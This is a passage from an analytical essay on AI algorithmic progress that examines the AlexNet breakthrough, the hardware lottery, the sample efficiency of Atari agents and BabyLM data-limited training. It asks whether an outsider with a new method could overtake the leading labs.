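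Speech recognition improved first. In 2009 a deep network did only slightly better than the best earlier system on a small standard test. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) summarised the larger gains that followed. On recorded telephone conversations, a deep network cut the share of words recognised wrongly from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. On voice searches, a deep network got 69.6 per cent of sentences right, and a strong older system got 63.8 per cent. By 2012 Google was using deep networks for voice search on Android phones.

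Image recognition followed that autumn. The ImageNet contest gave entrants about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. It scored programs by their top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the correct label wasn't among a program's five best guesses. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported a top-5 error of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

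Their network, now known as AlexNet, had eight layers and 60 million parameters. Training it took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which sold for about $500 each, and used roughly 5 × 10^17 operations. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on a larger collection of 15 million images. A single network trained only on the contest's images would still have won easily, with an error of 18.2 per cent.

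### A jump of three to six years

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures how far ahead of the earlier trend the result was. The best top-5 error fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to about 25.8 per cent in 2011, or 2.4 percentage points in a year. For the new result, AI Impacts used the 16.4 per cent error that the Toronto group achieved without the extra images. At the earlier rate, the fall from 25.8 to 16.4 per cent would have taken 3.9 years. It took one, so the result was about three years ahead of the trend.

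The answer depends on the scale used to measure improvement. Cutting an error rate from 50 to 49 per cent is easier than cutting it from 2 to 1 per cent, so AI Impacts also tried two scales on which improvements at low error rates count for more. The last column applies the same calculation to the winning error rate of 15.3 per cent.

| Scale | Jump measured by AI Impacts | Jump using the winning score |
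|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3 years | 3 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 4 years | 5 years |
| One divided by the error rate | 6 years | 7 years |

A jump of this size counts as a discontinuity if the threshold is several years of progress, but not if it is the ten years that AI Impacts requires. The baseline is also very weak, because the contest had run only twice before. The improvement wasn't limited to the contest's images, though. Krizhevsky and colleagues also cut the best published top-5 error on an older version of ImageNet, with 10,184 categories, from 60.9 to 40.9 per cent.

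In 2012, AlexNet became the first ImageNet entrant to beat the beginner's standard used in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, but it did not match a careful person. The better of two people who labelled the images for comparison had an error rate of 5.1 per cent, and deep networks first beat that rate in 2015. They therefore took about three years to cross the human range, using larger networks and the work of many laboratories.

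### Useful for fifteen years before the breakthrough

Deep learning was useful long before it became dominant. Besides reading cheques, it was used for handwriting recognition at Microsoft and for work on face detection, traffic signs and images of biological tissue, according to LeCun and colleagues. Mainstream computer-vision researchers still largely ignored convolutional networks until 2012. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, recalled that most of them saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

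This history partly supports Byrnes's scenario, because it shows that most experts can overlook a powerful method for many years. They did so even though banks were paying for it, so they could more easily neglect a method with no customers. But unlike the method in his scenario, deep learning was useful early, so anyone who followed speech recognition had about three years' warning before AlexNet.

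A reader of the *Understanding AI* article argues instead that the sceptics were right to doubt each component, and that only the combination of neural networks, graphics processors (GPUs) and a very large dataset worked. On this view, deep learning was like the copied steam engine.

The comparison fits the main ingredients better than the design details. Krizhevsky and colleagues removed or reduced several features of their network and measured how much worse it performed. The table gives results for a single network on test images from the 2010 contest.

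| Change | Rise in top-5 error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Half as many pattern detectors in each convolutional layer | 1.2 |
| No balancing of activity between neighbouring detectors | 1.2 |
| One view of each image instead of an average over ten | 1.3 |
| No overlap between the regions that the network summarises | 0.3 |

On those images the full network beat the best earlier method by 8.7 points. If the losses from the four changes added up, a version with all four would still have won by 4.7 points. So a clearly worse AlexNet would also have been a breakthrough, as Christiano would expect. Some features mattered more, because the network memorised its training images unless the researchers created altered copies of them and used dropout, which switches off random units during training.

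### More computation and better use of data

AlexNet was a much larger version of an old design. It had eight layers and 60 million parameters, compared with seven layers and 60,000 parameters in a network that LeCun described in 1998. GPUs trained it hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could have, according to Understanding AI. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected further improvements "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

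New ideas also helped, and some were very simple. The group used rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. An active unit passes a correction back without shrinking it. In one small test, a network with these units reached the same training error six times faster than one with older units. This was a real gain in compute efficiency, and the group used it to train a larger network. *Deep Learning for AI* calls the units' success "an unexpected and pleasant surprise", which supports Byrnes's belief that a short, valuable idea can go unused for decades.

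Deep networks also needed less data for speech recognition. The network with an 18.5 per cent error rate on telephone conversations had trained on 309 hours of speech, while a combination of older systems trained on about 2,000 hours had an error rate of 18.6 per cent. This large gain in sample efficiency took a lot of computation. Deng and colleagues recall that training was so slow, even on GPUs, that they couldn't run enough experiments to find out which parts of their method mattered.

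Nobody knows exactly how much computation the older methods would have needed to match AlexNet. The SVM that won in 2011 barely improved on the one that won in 2010, so perhaps no affordable amount would have been enough. In that sense deep learning was far more efficient at the new level of accuracy. But it gained that advantage by continuing to improve with more data and hardware, not by doing the old job on a much smaller machine.

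### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. They depend on multiplying large grids of numbers, which requires many simple calculations at once. Ordinary processors worked through instructions mostly one at a time and fetched data through a single narrow channel. Most of the special AI machines of the 1980s favoured LISP and Prolog, the programming languages of symbolic AI. GPUs, developed for graphics and video games, happened to suit neural networks much better.

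Hooker notes that Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats, and that another group did the same task a year later with two processor cores and four GPUs. According to *Deep Learning for AI*, neural networks had matched the best speech systems even earlier, when researchers ran them on unusually powerful parallel hardware. Hardware was one obstacle, but researchers also lacked rectified linear units, dropout and large labelled datasets.

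The hardware lottery may now hold back whatever comes next. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers could lead researchers to neglect better alternatives. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design that tracks how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. A learning method copied from the brain could have the same problem, as predictive coding already does.

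This makes it more plausible that a good method is being overlooked, but less plausible that an outsider could use it to overtake the labs on a gaming PC. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years. Flapping Airplanes could afford that, but an unknown group with a few graphics cards could not. The development time would also rule out an advance within months unless the chip already existed. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for future chips before they are widely available, which could shorten the delay and encourage manufacturers to build them.

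A faster route would be to rewrite the method so that it runs well on GPUs. The cost of using it could then fall as abruptly as the cost of training the cat recogniser did, and an outsider who found a way to do this could try it at once on rented hardware. This is probably the strongest hardware-lottery argument for a sudden advance.

Supporters of a weak method can also use the hardware lottery to excuse almost any failure. Hooker accepts that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on other hardware. One partial test is to count the operations a method needs on problems small enough for an ordinary processor, and check whether its advantage grows as the problems get harder.

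### Who profited, and how soon

Large companies were involved in deep learning before AlexNet. Researchers from Google, Microsoft and IBM co-wrote the 2012 review of deep learning in speech, and Google had given Hinton's Toronto group $600,000. The group was tiny, but Hinton had been well known in the field since the 1980s.

After the contest, the Chinese technology company Baidu offered $12 million for the group's work (Metz, *Genius Makers*). On a lawyer's advice, Hinton and his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, formed a company called DNNresearch, which had no products, and put it up for auction. Hinton travelled to Lake Tahoe for the sale in December 2012, two months after Krizhevsky had presented AlexNet in Florence (Metz 2021, *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*). Google won with a bid of $44 million, and the University of Toronto announced the purchase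 on 12 March 2013 in *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google*.

Others could still use the method after Google bought the company, because the group had published its results and released its GPU code. Hinton said the deal let him and his students publish "whenever and whatever we like" (The Varsity, *Google acquires U of T start-up*, 2013). By 2015 most major technology companies had deep-learning projects, and neural networks with no hand-written grammar were translating sentences about as well as the best existing systems.

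Nvidia, which had refused to give Hinton a free graphics card in 2009, gained far more than the inventors did. Understanding AI puts the company's market value at less than $10 billion in 2012 and more than $3 trillion by the time of the article. Sutskever later helped found OpenAI, so the paradigm change did help outsiders become leaders, but only years later and with a lot of outside funding.

### Which of the four claims fit

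The second claim, that someone will find a better method while the leading one still falls short, fits this history best. The older methods had not solved image recognition when deep learning overtook them. The comparison with language models is weaker because they are still improving quickly, whereas SVMs had almost stopped improving on ImageNet.

The history partly supports the third claim, that a method passes quickly through the human range once it works. Three years is quick compared with the decades that chess programs needed. But labelling photographs is a narrow skill, and a whole industry contributed to the progress during those years, so the history doesn't show that one small group could make the same progress alone in a few months.

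The fourth claim, that the finders keep their lead, fits this history badly. The Toronto group stayed independent for about five months after the presentation in Florence, and other researchers quickly adopted its method. Byrnes could answer that the group had little reason to keep a better image classifier secret, while the owners of a system that could run companies might behave very differently. That is true, but a group that wanted secrecy would have to choose it before knowing how valuable the method was. Byrnes himself says that researchers publish most of this kind of work while it still looks irrelevant.

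The deep learning precedent does not support the first claim, that the new method needs far less computing power. Deep learning won by using more computation than its rivals, and in 2012 an outsider could do this because $1,000 of graphics cards was more hardware than most vision researchers were using well. A training run of 10^26 operations is about 200 million times as large as AlexNet's, so an outsider can no longer win that way. A new method that, like deep learning, kept improving with more hardware would help the frontier labs most. To repeat the Toronto group's success with a few graphics cards, an outsider would need a method that does far more with each operation.

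## What fast-learning game agents show about room for better algorithms

An outsider with a few graphics cards can overtake the labs only if there is algorithmic headroom, meaning a gap between the efficiency of today's learning algorithms and the best possible efficiency. Nobody can measure this gap directly because the best possible algorithm is unknown, but video games provide indirect evidence. Between 2015 and 2021, researchers cut the amount of play an agent needs to reach a given score about 500-fold, so the early algorithms clearly used far more play than necessary. That is a saving in data, though, and doesn't necessarily mean a saving in computation, which is what an outsider lacks.

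### Practising inside a learned copy of the game

A model-free agent plays a game and adjusts its behaviour directly in response to rewards. A model-based agent also learns a world model of the game, which it uses to practise or to plan. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) describes an early model-based agent called SimPLe.

1. The agent plays the real game for 6,400 steps, choosing its actions at random the first time.
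2. The program trains a network on the recorded frames. The network learns to predict the next frame and the reward from the last four frames and the agent's action.
3. The agent plays inside this network, and reinforcement learning improves its choices there.

SimPLe runs the loop 15 times, taking about 100,000 steps in the real game and 15.2 million in the simulated one, or roughly 150 simulated steps for each real one. Errors in the predicted frames build up, so the program usually restarts the simulation from a real frame every 50 steps. Before each restart, it adds an estimate of the rewards still to come.

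Suppose an agent simulates three steps after moving left and three after moving right, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. Moving left earns one point on the third step and leads to a position the agent values at 2 more points. Moving right earns nothing at first but leads to a position the agent values at 2.5.

value of left = 0.9² × 1 + 0.9³ × 2 = 2.27

value of right = 0.9³ × 2.5 = 1.82

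Training therefore makes the agent more likely to move left, although it has tried neither move in the real game. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that an agent with an accurate model needs real play only to build and improve that model.

### The two-hour test

Kaiser and colleagues also introduced a test called Atari 100k. An agent gets 100,000 steps to learn each of 26 games from the Atari 2600, a games console of the 1970s and 1980s. Each step lasts four frames, so at 60 frames a second this comes to 111 minutes of play. Researchers compare the result with the score of a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours:

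human-normalised score = (agent − random play) ÷ (human − random play)

A score of 0 means the agent did no better than random play, and 1 means it matched the tester. In Breakout, random play scored 1.7 points and the tester scored 30.5. The agent EfficientZero scored 414.1, a normalised score of 14.3. Breakout alone adds more than half a point to EfficientZero's average over all 26 games. Researchers therefore also report the median and the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results.

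DQN, the first well-known deep-learning agent for Atari, played each game for 200 million frames. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) converts this to about 925 hours, or more than five weeks without a break. DQN got little out of each hour of play because it learned only from rewards, which are single numbers and often rare, and updated its network only once every four steps.

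### From SimPLe to EfficientZero V2

The table gives the main results, all but one of which date from before 2025. GPU-hours on different chips are only roughly comparable.

| Agent | Real play per game | Computation per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2015 | 925 hours | 12.5 million updates of a small network | 2.20 | 0.96 |
| SimPLe, 2019 | 2 hours | 15.2 million simulated steps | 0.44 | 0.14 |
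| EfficientZero, 2021 | 2 hours | 28 GPU-hours, plus hundreds of processor cores | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| BBF, 2023 | 2 hours | 5 GPU-hours | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| DreamerV3, 2023 preprint | 2 hours | 4–4.5 GPU-hours | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| EfficientZero V2, 2024 | 2 hours | Smaller network and fewer updates than BBF | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| Mixture-of-World Models, 2026 | 2 hours | About 3.5 hours of training | 1.10 | not given |

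EfficientZero made the largest single advance. Ye and colleagues started from MuZero, a descendant of AlphaGo Zero that learns a model of the game instead of receiving the rules. Before each move, it uses the model to search through possible continuations. They made three changes:

- They trained the model's prediction of the next embedding to match the embedding of the real next frame, much as a JEPA does.
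- They had the model predict the total reward over several steps. In Pong, it is easy to see that a motionless player will miss the ball, but hard to say in which frame the point will be lost.
- They recalculated the value of old positions using the current version of the agent, because the recorded rewards came from a weaker one.

After two hours of play, MuZero had a median score of 0.23. The three changes together raised it to 1.09. The median fell to 0.34 without the embedding prediction, to 0.55 without the summed rewards, and to 0.84 without the recalculated values.

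This was a small-scale example of a sudden advance from outside the leading labs. The group worked at universities and a research institute in China and the United States, though it built on a method that DeepMind had published. The best earlier median in its comparison was 0.42, up from SimPLe's 0.14, so EfficientZero's gain equalled roughly three to five years of progress at the previous rate, but that rate is based on only two results. Two of the three incomplete versions of EfficientZero would also have beaten the earlier record, so a weaker version could have appeared before the full one.

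AXIOM was compared with two other agents, BBF and DreamerV3. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron et al., 2023) describes BBF, a model-free agent with a 15-layer network in which each layer is four times the usual width. BBF updates this network eight times per step, 32 times as often as DQN. Such frequent updates would normally make the network overfit to its early experience, so BBF periodically resets part of it.

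*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) then improved EfficientZero's search and the way it learns from old recordings. The new agent beat the human tester on 15 of the 26 games, but it scored zero on Freeway and about a thousandth of the human level on Private Eye, a detective game. A year later, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still listed the agent as the record holder.

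Many of the 2026 papers have other aims. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) uses one model for all 26 games. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) presents Wayfarer, which did at least as well as DreamerV3 on a set of hard games when performance was averaged over all of training. However, both agents played for 200 million frames.

On the two-hour test, *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) reports a new best interquartile mean. A rival called *NASDAQ* (2026) had a mean of 0.93, compared with the 1.25 it reports for the published version of DreamerV3. The table above gives DreamerV3 a mean of 1.12, so small differences between the agents should not be given much weight. BBF is still a standard comparison, for example in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). According to *Sample-Efficient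 Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), researchers have barely explored combining BBF's larger networks with an ensemble (several networks that learn the same task).

### Diamonds in Minecraft

DreamerV3 is less impressive on Atari but works on a much wider range of tasks. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues tested it on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. One part of DreamerV3 predicts what will happen, a second estimates how valuable each situation is, and a third learns to act from simulated sequences of about 16 steps.

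DreamerV3 was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings or a sequence of easier lessons. A player must first find or make eleven other items, such as an iron pickaxe, in a world that is different every time. The preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every trained copy found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days at the game's normal speed. Scientific American (2025) reports Hafner's estimate that the first diamond takes around nine days of continuous play, while expert players need 20–30 minutes. The experts have already learned the game, though, so their time doesn't show how fast people learn it.

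Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft without playing the actual game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave it 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It learned a world model from the videos, then imitated the players, and finally practised inside the model. It found diamonds in 0.7 per cent of hour-long attempts and made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent.

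VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent, learned by imitation from 270,000 hours of video, about 100 times as much as Dreamer 4 used. Without practice in the game, VPT rarely got further than making sticks. But Dreamer 4 used between 256 and 1,024 of Google's AI chips, whereas DreamerV3 used one GPU. Learning from recordings matters more for robots than for games, because a robot that learns by trial and error can break things.

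### A 500-fold saving in play

DQN's 200 million frames are 500 times the 400,000 that Atari 100k allows. EfficientZero roughly matched DQN's performance, with a lower mean and a higher median. From DQN's publication in *Nature* in February 2015 to EfficientZero in November 2021 is 6.75 years:

yearly gain = 500^(1 ÷ 6.75) ≈ 2.5

The play needed therefore fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Spread over the whole period to December 2026, the same 500-fold saving comes to a factor of about 1.7 a year. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because EfficientZero V2 beats DQN on both measures and might match it with less than two hours of play.

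The size of the saving also depends on the comparison used. Schwarzer and colleagues write that BBF needs 500 times less data than DQN, but also that BBF after two hours of play roughly matches DQN after 256 hours. The second comparison gives a saving of about 130-fold, or a factor of 1.8 a year between 2015 and 2023.

### How much of the saving came from extra computation

SimPLe replaced real play with simulated play, which takes computation. BBF learned more from each step of play by updating a bigger network more often. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, ranks the larger network as the most important of BBF's improvements and the extra updates as the second. The DreamerV3 preprint also found that larger models and more updates each reduced the amount of play needed.

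By a rough estimate, BBF needs a 500th as much play as DQN but at least as much computation. In 100,000 steps it makes 800,000 updates, about a sixteenth of DQN's 12.5 million. But every layer is four times as wide, with four times as many inputs and outputs, so each needs about 16 times as many operations. These two effects cancel out, and BBF's extra layers add more computation.

Those who see much room for better algorithms can answer that extra computation did not help until researchers learned how to use it. SR-SPR, the agent BBF was developed from, got worse when Schwarzer and colleagues simply enlarged its network. BBF's interquartile mean score was 1.045, compared with 0.631 for SR-SPR, which used nearly the same amount of computation. EfficientZero scored 1.020 but took at least four times as long to run as BBF. Algorithms for learning from two hours of play have therefore come to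 need less computation as well as score higher.

More computation doesn't always produce a proportionate gain. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports that DIAMOND, a world-model agent that generates detailed images, took 145–150 hours per game on one RTX 3090, a gaming card. DreamerV3 took 4–4.5 hours on the same card. DIAMOND's mean score was 1.46, compared with 1.12 for DreamerV3.

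### Whether world models deserve the credit

Model-free agents kept up with agents that learn a model, which suggests that learning a model was not the main cause of the progress. After SimPLe appeared, other researchers adjusted the settings of Rainbow, an existing model-free agent, and it matched SimPLe, with each agent better on 13 of the 26 games. BBF later matched EfficientZero without simulating any play.

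Supporters of world models can reply that BBF is model-free only in how it chooses actions. It also learns to predict the embeddings of future frames, and its performance dropped substantially when Schwarzer and colleagues removed this task. They call the task's training goal "extremely similar" to the one that mattered most in EfficientZero. Prediction gives the network hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step, even when there is no reward.

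That reply supports learning by prediction more than it supports practice in a simulated world. It also only partly supports LeCun, because DreamerV3 learns mostly by reconstructing the pixels of each frame, which he considers wasteful. The common factor seems to be a rich training signal, and language models already get one from predicting text. The game results are therefore weak evidence that a world model would have the same advantage over a language model as EfficientZero had over DQN.

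### What people know before they start

People can learn a simple Atari game in minutes, which suggests that even the best agents have plenty of room to improve. But people begin the game with years of experience, while most of these agents start with random weights. A twenty-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has about 117,000 hours of experience and already knows that a ladder is for climbing and that a ball keeps moving.

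Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They altered a game's graphics to hide different kinds of familiar information, then measured how long people took to finish it. Some changes increased the time from 2 minutes to more than 20. General expectations, such as that the world contains objects and that similar-looking things behave alike, were especially important. AXIOM's designers built much of the same knowledge into it by hand.

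More than 20 minutes is still quick, and people who see room for better algorithms can point out that players managed it without many of their usual clues. The new graphics left players with other advantages, though, such as knowing how to plan and what a video game is. Finishing one game is also easier than reaching a high score on 26.

Byrnes reasonably counts childhood as part of the training run. The right comparison is then between a childhood and the whole training of an AI, and two hours of Atari play can't settle that comparison.

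### From simulators to other work

Like board games, video games are unusually easy to learn from, because they have fixed rules and show the score immediately. Researchers could also have tuned their agents to the 26 games in the test. EfficientZero's training restarted levels early to provide more varied experience, which the DreamerV3 preprint says makes its score hard to compare with others.

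The agents' designers have good answers to the charge that they tuned the agents to particular tests. Schwarzer and colleagues found that BBF scored lower on 29 other Atari games, but that its design changes generally helped even more there. Wang and colleagues found that EfficientZero V2 beat DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks, which included controlling simulated robots. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained Dreamer 4's world model on videos of a real robot, and people could then use it to simulate picking up objects or turning over a bowl.

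These answers show that the methods work beyond a few arcade games, but not that they would reduce the experience needed by as much in medicine or software, where an agent may wait months for a result. An efficient algorithm could be more valuable there because each result takes so long, but the agent would first need a good enough model of the work to practise in.

### Headroom in data and headroom in computation

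The Atari results show that better algorithms can greatly reduce the data an agent needs, at least when it learns a game from scratch. The evidence that they can also greatly reduce computation is much weaker. BBF's advantage over EfficientZero shows that some reduction was possible, but only among agents limited to two hours of play.

The DreamerV3 preprint reports that VPT needed 720 GPUs for nine days to learn to find diamonds in Minecraft, while DreamerV3 needed one GPU for nine days. A 720-fold reduction in GPU time would be close to what an outsider needs, but the two agents did different tasks. VPT used a mouse and keyboard and made its tools through the game's menus, while DreamerV3 had simpler commands and a setting that made blocks easier to break. Dreamer 4, which did use a mouse and keyboard, needed hundreds of chips, though it also had to learn entirely from recordings.

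Atari 100k can't measure how much computation better algorithms could save, because it limits how much an agent can play, and an agent with unlimited play might need fewer operations. A better experiment would allow unlimited play but limit the total number of operations, including those used for simulated play and for running the game. Researchers would test DQN, Rainbow, BBF, DreamerV3 and EfficientZero V2 on the same series of budgets, each ten times the last, and let the designers choose the network size and the amount of play for each budget.

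If the newer agents reached the same scores with a hundredth of the operations, that would show that better algorithms can substantially reduce computation. If DQN caught up, the progress since 2015 would have come mostly from using more computation to learn from less data. Some evidence supports each outcome. Wang and colleagues found that EfficientZero V2's lead over other methods narrowed as all of them got more play. But BBF was still ahead of its predecessors after a million steps, and by then it had matched Rainbow's performance after 20 million. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment on harder games to check that any advantage lasted.

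## Tests of learning from as little data as a human gets

Atari agents now need 500 times less play than they did in 2015, but the data gap between people and language models looks far larger than 500-fold. A child hears at most about 100 million words by adolescence, while a frontier model is trained on trillions. Several contests now measure how much a machine can learn from the amount of data a child gets.

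### How large the gap is

Children hear roughly 2–7 million words a year, so even a talkative household supplies only about 90 million by the age of 13. The contrast with language models, as Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues explain in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), is enormous. A model that reads 10^13 tokens, at about three-quarters of a word per token, reads 7.5 × 10^12 words:

7.5 × 10^12 ÷ 10^8 = 75,000

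Some models train on more text. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, trained on 36 trillion tokens, which raises the ratio to 270,000. Flapping Airplanes' claim that humans are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient is therefore reasonable as a count of words, though the upper end requires a younger child or a larger model. Core Automation, a start-up founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, wants to build models that need 100 times less data, according to The Decoder. Such a model would still need 750 times as many words as a child.

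The answer changes with what one counts.

| What counts as data | Human | Language model | Who gets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words by age 13 | 10^8 | 7.5 × 10^12 | Model, 75,000 times |
| Words by about age 3 | 10^7 | 7.5 × 10^12 | Model, 750,000 times |
| Bytes of sight by age 4 (LeCun) | 10^15 | 2 × 10^13 | Child, 50 times |
| The same, with a tenfold lower estimate for the optic nerve | 10^14 | 2 × 10^13 | Child, 5 times |

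Dina reports that in Paris in July 2026, LeCun was still making the argument from sight. One weakness of the argument is that children born blind also learn to talk and reason well. They still have touch and hearing, but they show that a person doesn't need 10^15 bytes of video to become intelligent.

Comparing word counts is also unfair because a frontier model knows law, medicine and dozens of languages that a 13-year-old doesn't. A fair ratio would compare the data each needs to reach the same ability. A model that had to know only what a teenager knows could presumably be trained on less text.

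The fair comparison also depends on how much evolution has already built into the brain. If the cortex starts near random, as Byrnes believes, childhood corresponds to a model's whole training run. If evolution has already done the equivalent of pretraining, a child is better compared to a pretrained model learning something new.

### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM, an annual contest since 2023, limits the amount of training text and compares what different networks learn from it. Entrants may use up to 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in Strict-Small. The organisers offer a collection that includes 29 million words of speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopaedia articles. Entrants can use their own text instead.

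One of the main tests, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences such as "the dogs by the gate bark" and "the dogs by the gate barks". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Other tests cover everyday knowledge and keeping track of which object is in which box.

In 2023 the best entries used LTG-BERT, a transformer adapted to small datasets. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) notes that a related design, GPT-BERT, won both text tracks in 2024. GPT-BERT learns partly by predicting the next word and partly by filling in words hidden at random. Hiding different words each time the network rereads a sentence gives it new exercises, whereas next-word prediction repeats the same ones. The added variety probably helps when text is scarce.

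One of the 2025 winners was a network that learned from a teacher model's feedback. Another was a diffusion language model, which starts from a heavily masked text and fills it in over several steps. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that entries beat the baselines in the Strict-Small and interaction tracks. GPT-BERT remained the organisers' main baseline for 2026, so progress at 100 million words seems to have slowed. The winners of all three tracks in a new Chinese contest also used a familiar design, the encoder, which reads the words on both sides of a gap (*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge*, 2026).

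Methods inspired by childhood have mostly done worse than changes to the network or its training goal. The most popular has been curriculum learning, which presents easy text before hard text. It brought little benefit in 2023, and Charpentier and colleagues again found other approaches more effective in 2025. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry trained on pictures as well as text beat the baselines, and none trained by interacting with another model beat the best text-only entries.

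*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes a model trained on conversations between children and adults. On a grammar test that uses children's vocabulary, it scored 65.5 per cent, compared with 77.7 per cent for a baseline trained on the full BabyLM collection. A participant in the 2024 contest was more hopeful, writing in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* that some inspiration from how people acquire language can improve learning. These experiments imitate childhood only crudely, since a network that reads transcripts in order of difficulty does not use language to get things from a parent, as a child does. Their failures are therefore better evidence about techniques for training transformers than about how children learn.

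Models have largely closed the gap with children on grammar. Warstadt and colleagues found that the best 2023 entries did better on the contest's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Wilcox (2025) concludes that models can learn robust grammar from as much data as a human gets, though not yet by mechanisms that resemble a child's.

But BabyLM models can't reliably follow a new instruction or pick up a task from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite research that found the internal circuits for this develop only after 2.5–5 billion tokens. A five-year-old can learn the rules of a new game from a short explanation, so this is a large part of the remaining gap between the models and humans.

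### Learning from one child's camera

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake at New York University trained a network on both words and a child's view, using 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained it to give similar embeddings to a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different embeddings to mismatched frames and words.

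The researchers then gave the network a word and four pictures from the child's surroundings. It chose the right picture 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 67 per cent. But on clean pictures of objects from elsewhere, the network trained on the child's data scored only 35 per cent, while CLIP was almost perfect.

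The result shows that ordinary networks can link words to objects from a small part of one child's experience. It is a weak test of whether they learn as efficiently as children, because the camera captured only about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours. Orhan and Lake also trained networks on 200 hours of video from a single child, without any words. On average, the best of these networks did about 70 per cent as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet. Both studies used existing learning algorithms, and their networks fell far short of a toddler's understanding.

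### Little text and unlimited computation

BabyLM models use very little computation. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the GPT-BERT baseline, with 120 million parameters and 1.6 billion tokens including repeats, needs:

6 × 1.2 × 10^8 × 1.6 × 10^9 ≈ 1.2 × 10^18 operations

One H100 could do that much computation in under an hour at realistic speeds. Even Byrnes's lowest estimate of the computation in a human childhood is 500 times as large. People may therefore learn more from each word partly because they use more computation on it.

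Over a childhood of 100 million words, the brain performs 6 × 10^15 operations per word at Carlsmith's preferred estimate of its speed. A training run of 10^26 operations on 7.5 × 10^12 words uses about 1.3 × 10^13 per word, some 450 times less. On Byrnes's lowest estimate, the brain uses only 6 × 10^12 per word, about half as much as the model. These figures are rough, since most of what a brain does has nothing to do with words, but they show that the brain, which learns from far fewer words than a frontier model, could be using more computation on each one.

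Stanford researchers tested how far computation can replace text in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). They fixed the text at 200 million tokens and let networks reread it. Larger networks eventually memorised the text instead of learning from it, so the researchers penalised large connection strengths about 30 times as heavily as usual. The loss then fell steadily with the number of parameters N:

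loss = E + A ÷ N^α

A and α are constants fitted to the results, and E is the loss that a network would approach as its size grew without limit. For example, if doubling a network's size twice lowered its loss from 4.0 to 3.6 and then to 3.4, further doublings would bring the loss closer and closer to 3.2, the value of E.

The researchers lowered this limit by training several networks separately and averaging their predictions, because separate networks make partly different mistakes. Their best method needed 5.17 times less data than the baseline, and they predicted that the advantage would persist with more text. It also improved scores on ordinary benchmarks by 9 per cent, and it cut the data needed for further training on mathematics by a factor of 17.5. A single network an eighth of the size, trained to copy the group, kept 83 per cent of the benefit of averaging. The smaller network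 takes less compute to run, but producing it still requires training the large ones.

NanoGPT Slowrun, an open contest that the research group Q Labs started in 2026, has similar rules. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. Within weeks the organisers reported that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had cut the data needed tenfold. A conventional run on ten times as much text would use a network of about 50 million parameters. By the formula used for GPT-BERT, one pass through the contest's text with the ensemble takes about 36 times as many operations as that whole run, and the entrants made several passes.

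These results matter for the leading labs, whose computing power is growing faster than the supply of text, but they do not help someone with a few graphics cards catch up.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

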